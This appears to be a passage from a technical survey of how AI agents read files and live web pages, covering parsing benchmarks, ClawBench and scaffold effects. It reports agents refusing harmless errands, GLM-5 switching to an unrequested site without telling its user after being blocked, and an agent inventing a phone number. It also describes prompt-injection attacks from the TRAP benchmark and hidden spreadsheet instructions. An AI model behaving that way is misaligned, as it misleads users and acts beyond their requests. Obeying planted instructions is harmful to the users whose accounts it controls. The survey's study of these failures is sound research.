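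*Magentic-One* (2024), Microsoft's team of cooperating agents, includes FileSurfer, which reads files through a read-only preview program that displays them as Markdown. It can also list and move through folders. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a later system that involves the user more closely, FileSurfer is a single model call with MarkItDown's tools in an isolated container.

The file agent in *AutoAgent* (2025) also opens files as Markdown. It can move up or down a page, find a phrase and ask a question about an image. If it can't open a file, it hands the job back so that a coding agent can try. This doesn't help when a file opens normally but loses information, such as the colours in a workbook.

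The case for converting files to Markdown is that one format covers almost everything. The agent can search it, a model without vision can read it, and conversion copies digits exactly as stored unless the file is a scan.

Other scaffolds render each page as an image, so the model can see its layout, colours, charts and handwriting. This works even for scans, but the model has to read every digit from the image, and a program must first lay out Office files as pages.

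The third option is to leave the file on disk and let the model write code to open it. As with web pages, this keeps long data out of the context window, and the model receives only what its program prints. With a file, the program can also read information that neither a page image nor a Markdown table contains.

### One spreadsheet, read three ways

Suppose travel.xlsx lists three offices' travel spending in thousands of pounds. The figures are invented.

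| Office | 2025 plan | 2025 actual | 2026 plan | 2026 actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 120 | 131 | 140 | 128 |
| South | 90 | 84 | 95 | 97 |
| West | 60 | 66 | 70 | 52 |
| Total | 270 | 281 | 305 | 225 |

In the workbook, "2025" and "2026" are merged headings, each spanning a "Plan" and an "Actual" column. South's 97 has a yellow background, which means it is provisional, according to a note under the table. The last total shows 225 instead of 277 because its formula, `=SUM(E3:E4)`, leaves out West. The user asks how much of the 2026 spending is confirmed. The answer is 128 + 52 = 180.

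MarkItDown reads workbooks with pandas, a Python library for tables, and returns roughly this:

```
| Office | 2025 | Unnamed: 2 | 2026 | Unnamed: 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NaN | Plan | Actual | Plan | Actual |
| North | 120 | 131 | 140 | 128 |
| South | 90 | 84 | 95 | 97 |
| West | 60 | 66 | 70 | 52 |
| Total | 270 | 281 | 305 | 225 |
| Yellow = provisional | NaN | NaN | NaN | NaN |
```

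Excel keeps the text of a merged heading only in its top left cell, and pandas fills the empty cells with "Unnamed" and "NaN". A careful model can still work out that the last column holds the 2026 actuals. It can tell from the note that one of the figures may be yellow, but not which one. It will probably answer 225, or 277 if it adds up the column itself.

Given a picture of the sheet, the model sees the merged headings and the yellow cell. It answers 180 if it reads the digits correctly, but misread cells were a common cause of lost points in the office tests described earlier. It can notice that the total is too low but can't tell why, because the picture shows only the formula's result. A wide sheet would also be split across several pages.

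With code, the model can open the workbook twice, once for what the author typed and once for the results that Excel stored:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook
typed = load_workbook("travel.xlsx")["Spending"]
stored = load_workbook("travel.xlsx", data_only=True)["Spending"]
print(typed.merged_cells)
for row in range(3, 7):
    cell = typed.cell(row, 5)
    print(cell.value, stored.cell(row, 5).value, cell.fill.fgColor.rgb)
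```

The program prints the merged ranges and then four lines. The line for South is `97 97 FFFFFF00`, where the last item is the code for yellow. The line for the total is `=SUM(E3:E4) 225 00000000`. The model can now answer 180 and warn the user that the total omits West.

The model succeeds only because the program read the sheet's colours and formulas. If the model had loaded the sheet into pandas, a natural first step, it would have received the same table that MarkItDown produces.

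| | Markdown | Page image | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact digits | Kept | The model must read them | Kept |
| Merged headings | Partly lost | Visible | Available on request |
| Yellow cell | Lost | Visible | Available on request |
| Formula behind the total | Lost | Lost | Available on request |

Code can also miss colours that are set by a rule. If a rule turns every overspend red, the cell's own colour setting stays unchanged, so the program has to find the rule and work out which cells it applies to. A picture of the sheet shows those cells in red.

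### A scanned page with two columns

An agent might have to read a scanned image of a page from a 1978 council report, with two columns of prose and a table of rents at the bottom of the right column.

MarkItDown extracts text that a PDF already contains, so it returns little or no text from a scanned report. Microsoft offers a plugin that sends such pages to a vision model for optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into text. According to K-Dense, if the developer hasn't supplied a model, the plugin uses the ordinary conversion without any warning. The agent could then conclude that the report is blank.

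Some scanners add a hidden layer of recognised text, but an agent may get that text in the wrong order. A PDF stores characters with their positions and often has no record of columns, so a converter may read straight across the page. If the first line of the left column is "The council agreed to sell" and the first line of the right column is "Rents rose by 4% after", the agent gets "The council agreed to sell Rents rose by 4% after".

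If a PDF page is a scan with no text layer, code has no characters to extract, so the program has to render the page as an image and pass it to an OCR program or to the model. The image keeps columns and tables in place, though faint digits may be hard to read. The program can crop and enlarge a table before passing it on.

### What goes wrong with each type

| File | Common failure | What the scaffold or agent can do |
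| --- | --- | --- |
| PDF | A scan has no text layer, or columns come out in the wrong order | Count the characters on each page and render pages that have almost none |
| Excel | Stored results are missing or out of date, or hidden sheets appear without a label | Read formulas and stored results, and list which sheets are hidden |
| Word | Tracked changes get lost in the conversion | Inspect the changes in the file itself |
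| PowerPoint | Slide images omit speaker notes, and text omits charts pasted as pictures | Return the notes and the slide image together |
| CSV | The wrong encoding turns "Zürich" into "ZÃ¼rich", or a decimal comma splits a number into two columns | Check the encoding and the separator before parsing |
| ZIP | The archive holds thousands of files, or a small one expands to fill the disk | List the contents first and cap the size and depth |
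| Audio and video | The transcript omits speakers, times and everything on screen | Keep the recording and extract frames when needed |
| Any long file | The output stops at a limit, and the rest looks as if it never existed | Report the full length and offer a search |

An agent can cause the Excel failure itself by writing formulas with a library such as openpyxl. The library doesn't calculate the results, so the file holds none until a program such as Excel opens and saves it. Before that, a program that reads only stored values may find them missing, as the anonymous MarkItDown Guide notes.

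Hidden content is also a security risk. MarkItDown includes hidden sheets, so a sheet the user never sees can contain instructions meant for the agent. K-Dense advises treating all converted text as untrusted data.

### How accurately programs turn pages into text

Benchmarks for document parsing test a program on pictures or PDFs of pages by comparing its output with a correct transcription. Older scoring methods can miss serious mistakes. If a program changes 1,250 to 1,350 on a long page, nearly every character still matches, so the score barely changes.

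Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, designed scores around the harm an error could do. Their test has 4,317 pages of business documents and public forms. For most parts of the test, the page score is

$$S = \min(m, c)$$

where $m$ measures how much of the content the program recovered and $c$ is a cap that falls with each serious error. A single critical error, such as a wrong value in a form, should cost at least ten points out of 100, however long the page is. On one page, Mistral's parser invented a table of percentages. An older metric gave its output 98.6, the same as a faithful one. The new scores were 58.7 and 100.

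The researchers ran 44 configurations of commercial parsers, general vision models and open models. Five of the top ten were:

| System | Overall | Text | Tables | Charts | Forms | Cost per 100 pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LlamaParse, Agentic Plus | 90.1 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 92.6 | 81.8 | $2.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 74.1 | 77.8 | $6.50 |
| LlamaParse, Cost Effective | 84.6 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 73.1 | 81.2 | $0.40 |
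| Gemini 4 Argon, low effort | 84.2 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 68.2 | 77.2 | $2.70 |
| Datalab, Accurate | 81.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 75.8 | $1.00 |

The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaParse, and they decided how severe each error is, which is a good reason to discount small leads. Opus 5.5 beat the top parser on text and nearly matched it on tables, and about 70% of its overall deficit came from charts. Chart scores ranged from 1.2 to 92.6 across all the systems tested, partly because several parsers describe a chart by default without extracting its data.

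*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tests how image quality affects document parsing. Language models wrote 1,475 pages as HTML, so the correct text is known exactly. Each page has three versions: a clean image, one with simulated damage, and a real capture, such as a phone photograph of a printout. Across 58 models, the average score fell by 3.3 points with simulated damage and 11.6 with real captures.

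General vision models lost 9.3 points on real captures, while specialist systems that first divide the page into regions lost 14.2. TeleOCR, a specialist, had the best score on clean pages (87.2) but lost 18 points on real captures. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost only four and had the best score on real captures (75.7). An agent that receives photographed receipts should therefore not rely on a ranking made from clean PDFs.

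Reading order needs a separate check. GLM-5.3-Flash had the highest average score for text, formulas and tables, but scored 60.4 on reading order, against TeleOCR's 75.1. Parsers can also drop content in ways that are hard to notice. One omitted the label "Social" and its 25% weight from a table of three ratings but kept all three scores, so a reader could easily attach a score to the wrong label.

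PDF parsers have more trouble with old scans than with multi-column pages. The olmOCR-Bench benchmark runs more than 7,000 pass-or-fail checks on about 1,400 PDF pages, according to the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026). *Youtu-Parsing* (2026) reports that three parsers from 2025 and early 2026 passed 70% to 83% of the checks on multi-column pages but only 37% to 41% of those on old scans. Newer systems may do better.

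### Answering questions from text or from pictures

An agent usually reads a document to answer a question, which rarely requires a perfect transcription. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2026) tested which input format works best for this purpose. Each of four commercial models received a whole document of up to 50 pages as OCR text, as page images or as both. The documents came from ServiceNow's internal support articles and from MMLongBench-Doc, a public set of long PDFs.

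| What the model received | Correct, support articles | Correct, long PDFs | Cost per 100 questions | Seconds per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 63.0% | 57.1% | $1.48 | 3.7 |
| Page images | 69.8% | 65.6% | $2.78 | 7.0 |
| Both | 72.3% | 64.2% | $3.51 | 7.3 |

Reading pages as images scored seven to nine points higher than reading them as text, but took about twice the time and money. The support articles favored images because 94% of the questions about them depended at least partly on something visual. The text also came from an OCR program, so some of the gap may come from recognition errors that a digital PDF's own text would not contain.

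Text and images often failed on different questions. On 19% to 25% of questions, depending on the model and collection, only one form led to the right answer, usually the image. Pottanigari and colleagues trained a simple program to choose between them based on the question's wording. On documents it had not seen, the program scored 2.6 points higher than always sending text and cut the typical wait by 30% compared with always sending images. Because of the providers' limits, they sent images of at most 50 pages. Text did better on longer documents, since only the text covered the whole file.

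In *Found but Not Read*, Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied why a model misses information printed on a page it has been given. They wrote 2,346 questions about digital documents and gave a small open model, Qwen3-VL-2B, 16 page images that nearly always included the right page. In some runs they added short passages of text from the same pages. When the answer was in a single passage, the model answered 35.0% of questions correctly from the images alone, 50.6% with OCR text added, and 69.1% with the PDF's exact text.

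The model could read the passages as images but couldn't find them among 16 dense pages. When the researchers added the same passages as pictures cut from the pages, the model gained about nine-tenths as much as it had from OCR text. When they drew red boxes around those passages on the full pages, it gained nothing.

On MMLongBench-Doc, adding extracted text raised accuracy by 8.5 points on questions about prose but lowered it by 4.6 points on questions about charts and figures. A chart's labels may mislead a model more than they help when they are listed without their positions.

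These were small models, and the benefit shrank as model size increased. On the single-passage questions, the exact text added 36 points for the smallest Qwen3-VL model and 23 for one four times as large. Pottanigari and colleagues found mixed results for stronger commercial models. Adding text to images raised GPT-5.4's score on the support articles by nearly six points when the model was given the right pages. It lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by nearly seven points when the model was given whole long PDFs.

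### Files in GAIA

*GAIA* (2023) is the best-known test of agents that includes file reading. Some of its questions come with attachments, and the people who wrote and answered them listed tools such as PDF viewers, PowerPoint viewers and spreadsheet programs. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) gives an example where the attachment is a picture of a Python script, and the agent has to read the picture, run the code and browse the web to answer.

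When the GAIA benchmark came out in 2023, people answered 92% of its questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins about 15%. The Tongyi agent, which has a `parse_file` tool, later scored 70.9%. In early 2026, Zhu and colleagues listed scores of 74.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, 76.7% for GPT-5 and 78.2% for their own agent.

Those totals are a poor measure of how well an agent reads files. Zhu and colleagues' agent has the highest score in that table, although its only tools are search and visit. Either the test left out the questions with attachments, as it did for QUEST, or missing them lowered the agent's score only slightly. A score for the attachment questions alone, broken down by file type, would be more useful.

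### Which route for which file

For a digital PDF, the evidence supports using text to find the right passage and an image to read anything visual. Text takes less compute, works for files of any length and helps a model locate evidence, while images do better on charts and figures. An agent could search the extracted text, then request an image of the page it needs or a crop of that page. Xia and colleagues' results support using crops, but they tested them on small models and didn't have an agent choose the pages.

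For scans and photographs, the agent needs a picture or OCR text, because there may be nothing else to read. General vision models handled poor images better than specialist systems that work region by region. Either way, the agent should check important numbers against an enlarged crop.

The case for code is strongest for spreadsheets, but much of it rests on what the file format stores. Only code reached the formula in the travel example, and only code can process a large sheet without the agent reading it all. K-Dense recommends MarkItDown for getting an overview and direct access to the workbook for numerical work. The closest measured result is Artificial Analysis's comparison of code with a browser on Office files. It also favoured code, but it doesn't show how code compares with a Markdown table or a single page image. CSV files suit code for the same reasons, and they have no layout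 for code to miss.

Slide decks have the least direct evidence. ServiceNow's support articles are the closest match, because they are short and full of screenshots. On those articles, the models did best on average when given both text and images. The text from a slide deck should include the speaker notes, because they don't appear in images of the slides.

A useful experiment would give one agent the same few hundred attachments by each route in turn, then with all three routes available. Its spreadsheet questions should cover plain values, formulas, colours and hidden sheets in equal numbers, because a test of only plain values would favour Markdown. The experiment should also count the wrong answers the agent gives without warning, since a converter that drops a yellow cell returns no error.

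## What goes wrong on live and changing pages?

A live web page can change between an agent's observation and its next click, differ from one visitor to another, or fail to load. These problems can be hard to notice because the tool often still returns something that looks like a page.

### Text that hasn't arrived yet

Suppose a user asks when the last number 14 bus leaves, and the bus company's site builds its timetable with a script. A page reader that doesn't run scripts gets only the heading, and the agent may tell the user that the company doesn't publish its times.

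Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Semantics Delivery Network*, sent 100 queries to a search service and fetched the top five results for each. At least 39% of the 500 URLs lost more than half of their text when scripts didn't run, and about 19% blocked the fetcher. An agent that opens five results should expect about one of them to block it. That does little harm when several pages give the same fact, but some information, such as a bus timetable, may be on only one page.

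Running the scripts solves only part of the problem. In a larger sample of 1,430 addresses from search results, Cloudflare's cloud browser got usable text from at most 75%. Hua and Xiao don't break down the failures by cause, but they list blocking, pages built by scripts, and timeouts as the usual obstacles.

Running the scripts also moves far more data. For the median query in Hua and Xiao's pipeline, the HTML of the five pages came to 761 KB, while rendering them fully in a browser took 18.1 MB. The passages passed to the model came to 7.1 KB, or roughly 1,800 tokens. The HTML would fill about 190,000 tokens if the scaffold sent it to the model untouched. Scaffolds normally strip it first, so the extra data uses the time and traffic of the fetching service and the websites. Hua and Xiao want to build a network that would clean each page once for everybody, so they have a reason to stress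 the waste. The size of the gap also depends on how few passages their pipeline kept.

A browser agent avoids the empty page but has to decide when a page is ready. After a flight search, the results page may at first show "0 flights", with the flights appearing two seconds later. If the scaffold captures the page before then, the agent may report that no airline flies that route. A scaffold can wait until network traffic stops, but on a page with adverts or a live chat it may never stop. Waiting for a particular element works better, provided the scaffold knows which one. Otherwise the model has to recognise a spinner or a grey placeholder and choose to wait.

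Old content that looks finished is harder to catch. When an agent changes the delivery postcode in a shopping basket, the site may take a second to recalculate the total. An agent that reads the page immediately gets the old total, which looks plausible and has no spinner beside it to show that an update is pending.

Endless scrolling also hides text, because the page loads only some of the listings at first, perhaps twenty, and requests more each time the visitor nears the bottom. An agent asked for the cheapest flat might compare the first twenty and answer confidently, although the site has 312. Some pages also delete listings that have scrolled out of view, so even a full accessibility tree holds only the part of the list near the screen, and the agent has to record what it has seen before it scrolls. It can often avoid the problem by sorting by price, or at least detect missing listings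 by checking its count against the number of results the page displays.

### Controls that move, disappear or carry the wrong name

A page that redraws itself can leave the agent with stale element ids. Suppose a shop drops a sold-out item from the basket just before the agent clicks the third Remove button. If the scaffold numbers the buttons by position, the agent deletes the wrong item. If the ids carry version numbers, as in Vardanyan's scaffold, the click returns an error instead.

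An error message helps only if the model responds to it. In *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash tried to create a poll on the scheduling site Doodle. It sent a call with an invalid action name, which the scaffold rejected. The model then kept adding "Inner" to the end of the element's id. It got the same rejection in 125 of its 163 turns and ran out of time without ever requesting a new snapshot or correcting the action name.

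Overlays such as cookie notices, newsletter offers and chat windows can catch a click meant for the button beneath. Many appear after a delay, so the agent's last observation may not include them. Closing a cookie notice can also mean consenting to tracking, which is the user's decision, and "Accept all" is usually the easiest button to find.

A control can also be in the right place but have the wrong name. Developers can give an element an ARIA label, a name for screen readers that replaces the visible text in the accessibility tree. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026), from the web consultancy Merj, describes a test in which two buttons had misleading labels. One agent had to save a document, and it clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs. This suggests that the agent trusted the label over the text on the screen.

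Merj built the test as one of 100, so it doesn't show how often real sites have such labels. Zecchini also warns that results like this hold only for particular versions of a model, because an agent that failed a test in December 2025 might pass it now. The article claims more broadly that many agent failures come from the same faults that make sites hard to use with a screen reader. That is plausible, since many agents read the accessibility tree, but the article gives no count to support it, and Merj sells advice on websites.

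A site's owner probably wouldn't learn of the Cancel problem, because an agent that can't save a document usually retries, gives up and tells its user that it couldn't finish, while a person may complain to the site.

### Pages that depend on the visitor

A server can send different content depending on the visitor's location, language, device, cookies and account. Sites also run experiments that show visitors different layouts. An agent running in an American data centre for a user in Leeds may find prices in dollars and a notice that the shop doesn't deliver to Britain, and report them accurately even though they don't apply to the user.

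Agents are especially prone to this because many start each task in a clean browser with no cookies. Every site treats them as first-time visitors, so they get the cookie notice, sign-up offer and default region that a regular customer has already dealt with. A developer can run the browser in the user's region or reuse a browser profile the user has already set up. Reusing a profile also gives the agent access to any accounts the user is logged into.

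Location also complicates research on agents. *RADAR* (2026) tested how well agents could use government portals in different countries, running every test from one cloud region in the United States. The results reflect what a visitor from abroad would get, and the paper notes that some portals may behave differently for visitors inside the country.

### Logins and blocked visitors

A login wall stops an agent because a site recognises a signed-in user by a cookie stored in that user's browser, and the agent's browser doesn't have it. An agent asked to reorder last week's groceries can open the shop's site but can't see the past order. The user can sign in and hand the session over, or the scaffold can fill in a stored password without showing it to the model, as H Company's scaffold does. When the site sends a one-time code to the user's phone, the agent has to stop and ask for it.

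Sites block automated visitors deliberately, because they can copy content, buy up tickets or create fake accounts, and they use the site's servers without looking at its adverts. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare figures from mid-2025 showing that Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor Google sent back, OpenAI's 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default.

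Those crawlers collect pages in bulk, while an agent may visit one shop for one customer. Blocking software often can't tell who sent a visitor. It checks the network address, browser and behaviour, and an agent working for a legitimate customer can resemble a scraper on all three. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) tested automated tools against several kinds of defence and found that a combination of defences stopped most of the tools.

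A site that blocks an agent may return an error, but it may also return an ordinary page with a puzzle or a short notice about checking the browser. A page reader passes that notice on as the page's text, and a summarising model may then report, for example, that the page contains no opening hours. Scaffolds should therefore label blocks explicitly. *RADAR* marked portals that actively rejected the agent "blocked", and marked those that failed because of server or network errors "inaccessible" after up to three attempts. An agent can retry after a server or network error. If it is blocked, it should tell the user, or use the site's own programming interface if there is one.

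Agents often do neither. In one ClawBench task, GLM-5 had to apply for a flat on the property site Zillow and ran into a check that visitors are human. The model recognized the check, spent many turns on it, and then moved to another property site that the user hadn't mentioned. It typed "Toronto downtown" into the search box there and stopped, without telling the user that Zillow had blocked it.

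### Instructions planted in a page

A page can also contain text written to mislead the agent, like the hidden instructions that the Comet browser followed. Anyone who can write a product review, a profile or a calendar invitation can attempt this attack, known as prompt injection. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested it on working copies of six sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They combined 18 ordinary tasks, such as checking a calendar event, with 35 planted messages that urged the agent to click a button or link to an outside site. A click counted as a successful attack, since the attacker would control everything the agent read from then on. Across six models and 3,780 runs, 25% of the attacks succeeded, from 13% against GPT-5 to 43% against DeepSeek-R1. Llama 4 Maverick's low rate of 17% may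 partly reflect weakness at the tasks themselves, because it completed only 22% of them even without an attack. Rewording the messages to mention the details of a calendar task raised successes on that task from 7 to 39 out of 210.

All six models date from 2025 and Korgul and colleagues tested no defences, so these rates don't describe current products. Builders can now combine the defences covered earlier, such as limits on which addresses an agent may fetch, classifiers that check screenshots, pruning, and a confirmation step before a purchase or deletion. None of these stops every attack, and Anthropic still warns that planted instructions sometimes work on Claude, so an agent that reads strangers' text should not have access to passwords and payments it doesn't need.

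### What live pages cost an agent that only reads

In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same research tasks on the live web and on saved pages, using the same models and scaffold. They made the saved version by downloading the reference pages that came with each benchmark and checking the copies by hand.

| Test | Model | Score on the live web | Score on saved pages | Input tokens, live | Input tokens, saved |
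| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL web search | Qwen3-30B | 24.5% | 59.0% | 126,900 | 16,900 |
| BFCL web search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% | 66,200 | 36,800 |
| MultiAgentBench research | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 33.3% | 141,500 | 51,700 |
| MultiAgentBench research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% | 181,300 | 184,400 |

All four scores were higher with saved pages than on the live web, and the run records show three causes. Some reference pages had disappeared from the live web, some sites returned empty or garbled text to automated visitors, and the live tools returned so many adverts and menus that they left too little room for the useful text. The third cause fits the token counts for Qwen3-30B, which took the same number of steps in both settings but read more than seven times as much text on the live web.

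The gap overstates the harm done by live pages, because the saved collection was small and consisted of the pages that contain the answers, which made the right page much easier to find. Zhu and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the whole gap to the changing web. The models are also old, and the stronger of the two on the BFCL test lost only 7.5 points. Even so, a run on the live web may fail because a page no longer exists, and you can't tell from a score which runs failed for that reason.

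### ClawBench

ClawBench (April 2026) tests whether agents can finish ordinary errands on real websites. Its 153 tasks cover 144 sites and include ordering food, applying for jobs and booking appointments. People suggested tasks on sites they use, and the researchers removed any that required a phone code, an identity check or a real payment they couldn't block. A person then completed each remaining task in the same recording set-up that the agents would use, so every task was possible at the time.

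Testing purchases on real shops would normally mean buying things. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by identifying, for each task, the request that the browser sends to place the order or submit the form. When an agent's browser sends that request, the software records its contents and blocks it before it reaches the site. All earlier steps happen on the real website.

A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compares the agent's run with the human one and gives a pass or a fail. It agreed with human judges on 93% of the runs by Sonnet 4.6 itself and 85% of those by GPT-5.4. Eight models took the test with the same scaffold and a 30-minute limit:

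| Model | Tasks passed | Median browser calls per run | Average cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 | $0.11 |

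No model passed 68 of the tasks. At Sonnet's rate, each passed task cost about $22.50. Sonnet's median run took about ten minutes, while the people took four and a half.

Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet's failed runs and labelled the causes. A few runs had more than one.

| Cause | Runs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site blocked the agent | 8 | Zotero's check for automated browsers |
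| The agent stopped before the final submission | 7 | A half-finished car listing on AutoTrader |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | On Instacart, it entered an email address and went no further |
| The agent chose the wrong product | 4 | An item on DoorDash |
| The agent kept acting on a changing page without progress | 3 | 1,204 actions on Airbnb before time ran out |
| The agent made up details | 2 | An invented phone number on a Make-A-Wish form |

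Better clicking wouldn't fix most of these. The blocks and logins account for up to half of the sampled failures. On the whole benchmark, Sonnet failed 102 tasks, so if the sample is typical, the number of tasks it lost to blocks and logins is about

$$102 \times \frac{8 + 5}{26} = 51$$

Blocks and logins stopped the agent on a third of the 153 tasks. An agent that still failed those tasks but completed all the others would score about 67%. This figure is rough because the sample is small and a more careful agent might have got through some of the login pages.

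The early stops are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe them as hesitation before the last step, and many runs by other models did reach the final confirmation without sending it. But in their main example, a purchase on the cosmetics site Soko Glam, the record ends while Sonnet is still typing the street address. It seems as likely that the software cut off the run as that the agent abandoned it. The shop's page had already sent a request with empty address fields that matched the one the software was waiting for, which may have contributed to the early stop.

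The "wrong product" label is also doubtful in at least one case. A DoorDash task asked for a Big Mac and one 20-piece box of McNuggets. Sonnet added a 20-piece box, and the judge marked it down because the person had ordered two boxes of ten. Sonnet described both items in its basket as correct but never completed the checkout, so the run would have failed anyway.

ClawBench also passes some runs that never sent the final request. The eight models passed about 215 of their 1,224 runs, but the software intercepted a final request in only 111. At least 100 passes must therefore have gone to runs that the judge thought had stopped at an acceptable point. The judge also passed the run with the invented phone number. A user who has to press the last button and correct the phone number might reasonably disagree with the judge.

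A second, stricter version of ClawBench has 130 tasks on 63 sites, and a run passes only if the agent sends the right final request with the right contents. In a snapshot from May 2026, TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* page listed a best score of 18.5%. That agent sent a matching final request in 63 of the 130 tasks, but the contents were right in only 24. The score isn't comparable with the 33.3% on the first version, because the tasks and rules both changed.

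### Copies of websites against the real ones

Researchers have tested web agents on both copied and live sites for years. WebArena uses copies that the tester hosts, so the agent can delete posts or place orders safely, and every run starts from the same state. The copies don't block anyone, change their layout or require a code from the user's phone. WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web use live sites, but Zhang and colleagues class the tasks in both benchmarks as read-only, meaning the agent looks for a product or a flight but doesn't buy it.

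| Benchmark | Where the agent works | Tasks and sites | Score in 2025 | Score in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena | Copies of sites | 812 tasks, 5 sites | 58.1% (OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent) | 66.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the corrected WebArena-Verified) |
| WebVoyager | Real sites | 643 tasks, 15 sites | 87% (OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent) | 90.6% (an agent using GPT-5) |
| Online-Mind2Web | Real sites | 300 tasks, 136 sites | 42.3% (GPT-5) | 97.0% (Browser Use's hosted agent) |

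The 2025 scores for OpenAI's agent come from the news site gentic.news. The newer ones come from Neurohive's benchmark article *ClawBench* and Wizwand's list of published results, *Browser Use on WebVoyager*. Princeton researchers ran the GPT-5 test on Online-Mind2Web themselves. The 97.0% comes from Steel, a browser company that keeps its own list of scores.

Xue, Qi and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web because the WebVoyager scores looked too good. When they released it in April 2025, agents did far worse on it than their makers had reported on WebVoyager. Apart from OpenAI's Operator, many recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. A year later, scores on Online-Mind2Web were near the maximum too. Part of the rise from 42% to 97% comes from different scaffolds and judges. For instance, Steel notes that OpenAI used its own screenshot-based judge for the 93.0%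 it reported for GPT-5.4. But judging alone can't explain a gap of more than 50 points, and TinyFish, a company that scored 90.0%, published the records of all 300 of its runs. In December 2026 Artificial Analysis described other public browser benchmarks as near saturation as well.

These scores are not on one scale, and GPT-5.4 is the clearest example. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 93.0% on Online-Mind2Web, while Zhang and colleagues measured 6.5% on ClawBench. Both tests use real websites, so live sites alone can't explain the difference.

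### Why office work looks solved and errands on live sites did not

The best models score 98% on Artificial Analysis's office tasks and a third as much on ClawBench. Scoring differences explain some of this gap. The office grader gives partial credit, so an agent that gets 29 of 30 cells right loses one item, but an agent that gets 29 of 30 fields right in a ClawBench job application can lose the whole task. The stricter rule is fair, since an application with the wrong phone number is close to useless, but it makes the same skill look much worse.

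The tasks also differ. An office agent works in three familiar programs, has its files from the start, and can inspect and correct its work before it finishes. A ClawBench agent gets a different site for nearly every task and has to handle that site's forms, error messages and account rules. Many of its tasks end with a step that a real user couldn't easily undo.

Blocks and logins limit what an agent can do, largely regardless of the model's skill. No site in the office tests tried to keep the agent out. On ClawBench, by the estimate above, blocks and logins kept the best model from completing up to a third of the tasks. Progress there depends partly on sites accepting agents that identify themselves and act for a known customer.

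Refusals and early exits also lower some scores. Zhang and colleagues report that models sometimes declined harmless errands because their safety training made them wary of consequential actions, but don't give a count. GPT-5.4's median run made four browser calls and sent no network requests, so the model never loaded a website in at least half of its runs. Those runs show that GPT-5.4 stopped early in this scaffold, but not how well it would have filled in the forms.

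Finally, all the models ClawBench tested in April came out before the ones that scored 98% on office work. In late July, Steel still listed Sonnet 4.6's 33.3% as the best score on ClawBench's first version. Since scores on Online-Mind2Web more than doubled in about a year, current models would probably score well above ClawBench's published figures. Early exits, loops and wrong orders should become less common as models improve, but blocks probably won't unless sites change how they treat agents.

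## How much depends on the scaffold and how much on the model?

GPT-5's score of 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web, given earlier, came from one scaffold. In a different scaffold, it scored 32.0% on the same 300 live-site tasks. Leaderboards often list such scores under the model's name, and builders disagree about how misleading that is.

Some builders expect better models to make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary. A scaffold may trim pages, write plans or check for failed clicks because the current model does these things badly, but a later model may do them well. These builders keep the scaffold simple so that they have little to remove when the next model arrives.

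Others hold that a score always measures a model and a scaffold together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bases this view on the fact that a model receives only what the scaffold puts into its input. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake that the scaffold leaves out of its input.

Zhang and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from coding. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same scaffold. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. This comparison exaggerates the scaffold's importance, because the top six models on any leaderboard tend to be close together. Zhang and colleagues also limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar ability. One of their examples even supports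 simple scaffolds. When the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to two, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

### The same models in two browsing scaffolds

The best browsing data come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which covers 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, run at a cost of about $40,000. On Online-Mind2Web, it compares SeeAct, which works from screenshots, with Browser-Use, which controls the browser through Playwright.

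| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use | SeeAct's lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 42.3% | 32.0% | +10.3 |
| o3, medium effort | 39.0% | 29.0% | +10.0 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 32.0% | 20.0% | +12.0 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 31.7% | 18.3% | +13.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | 36.3% | −6.0 |
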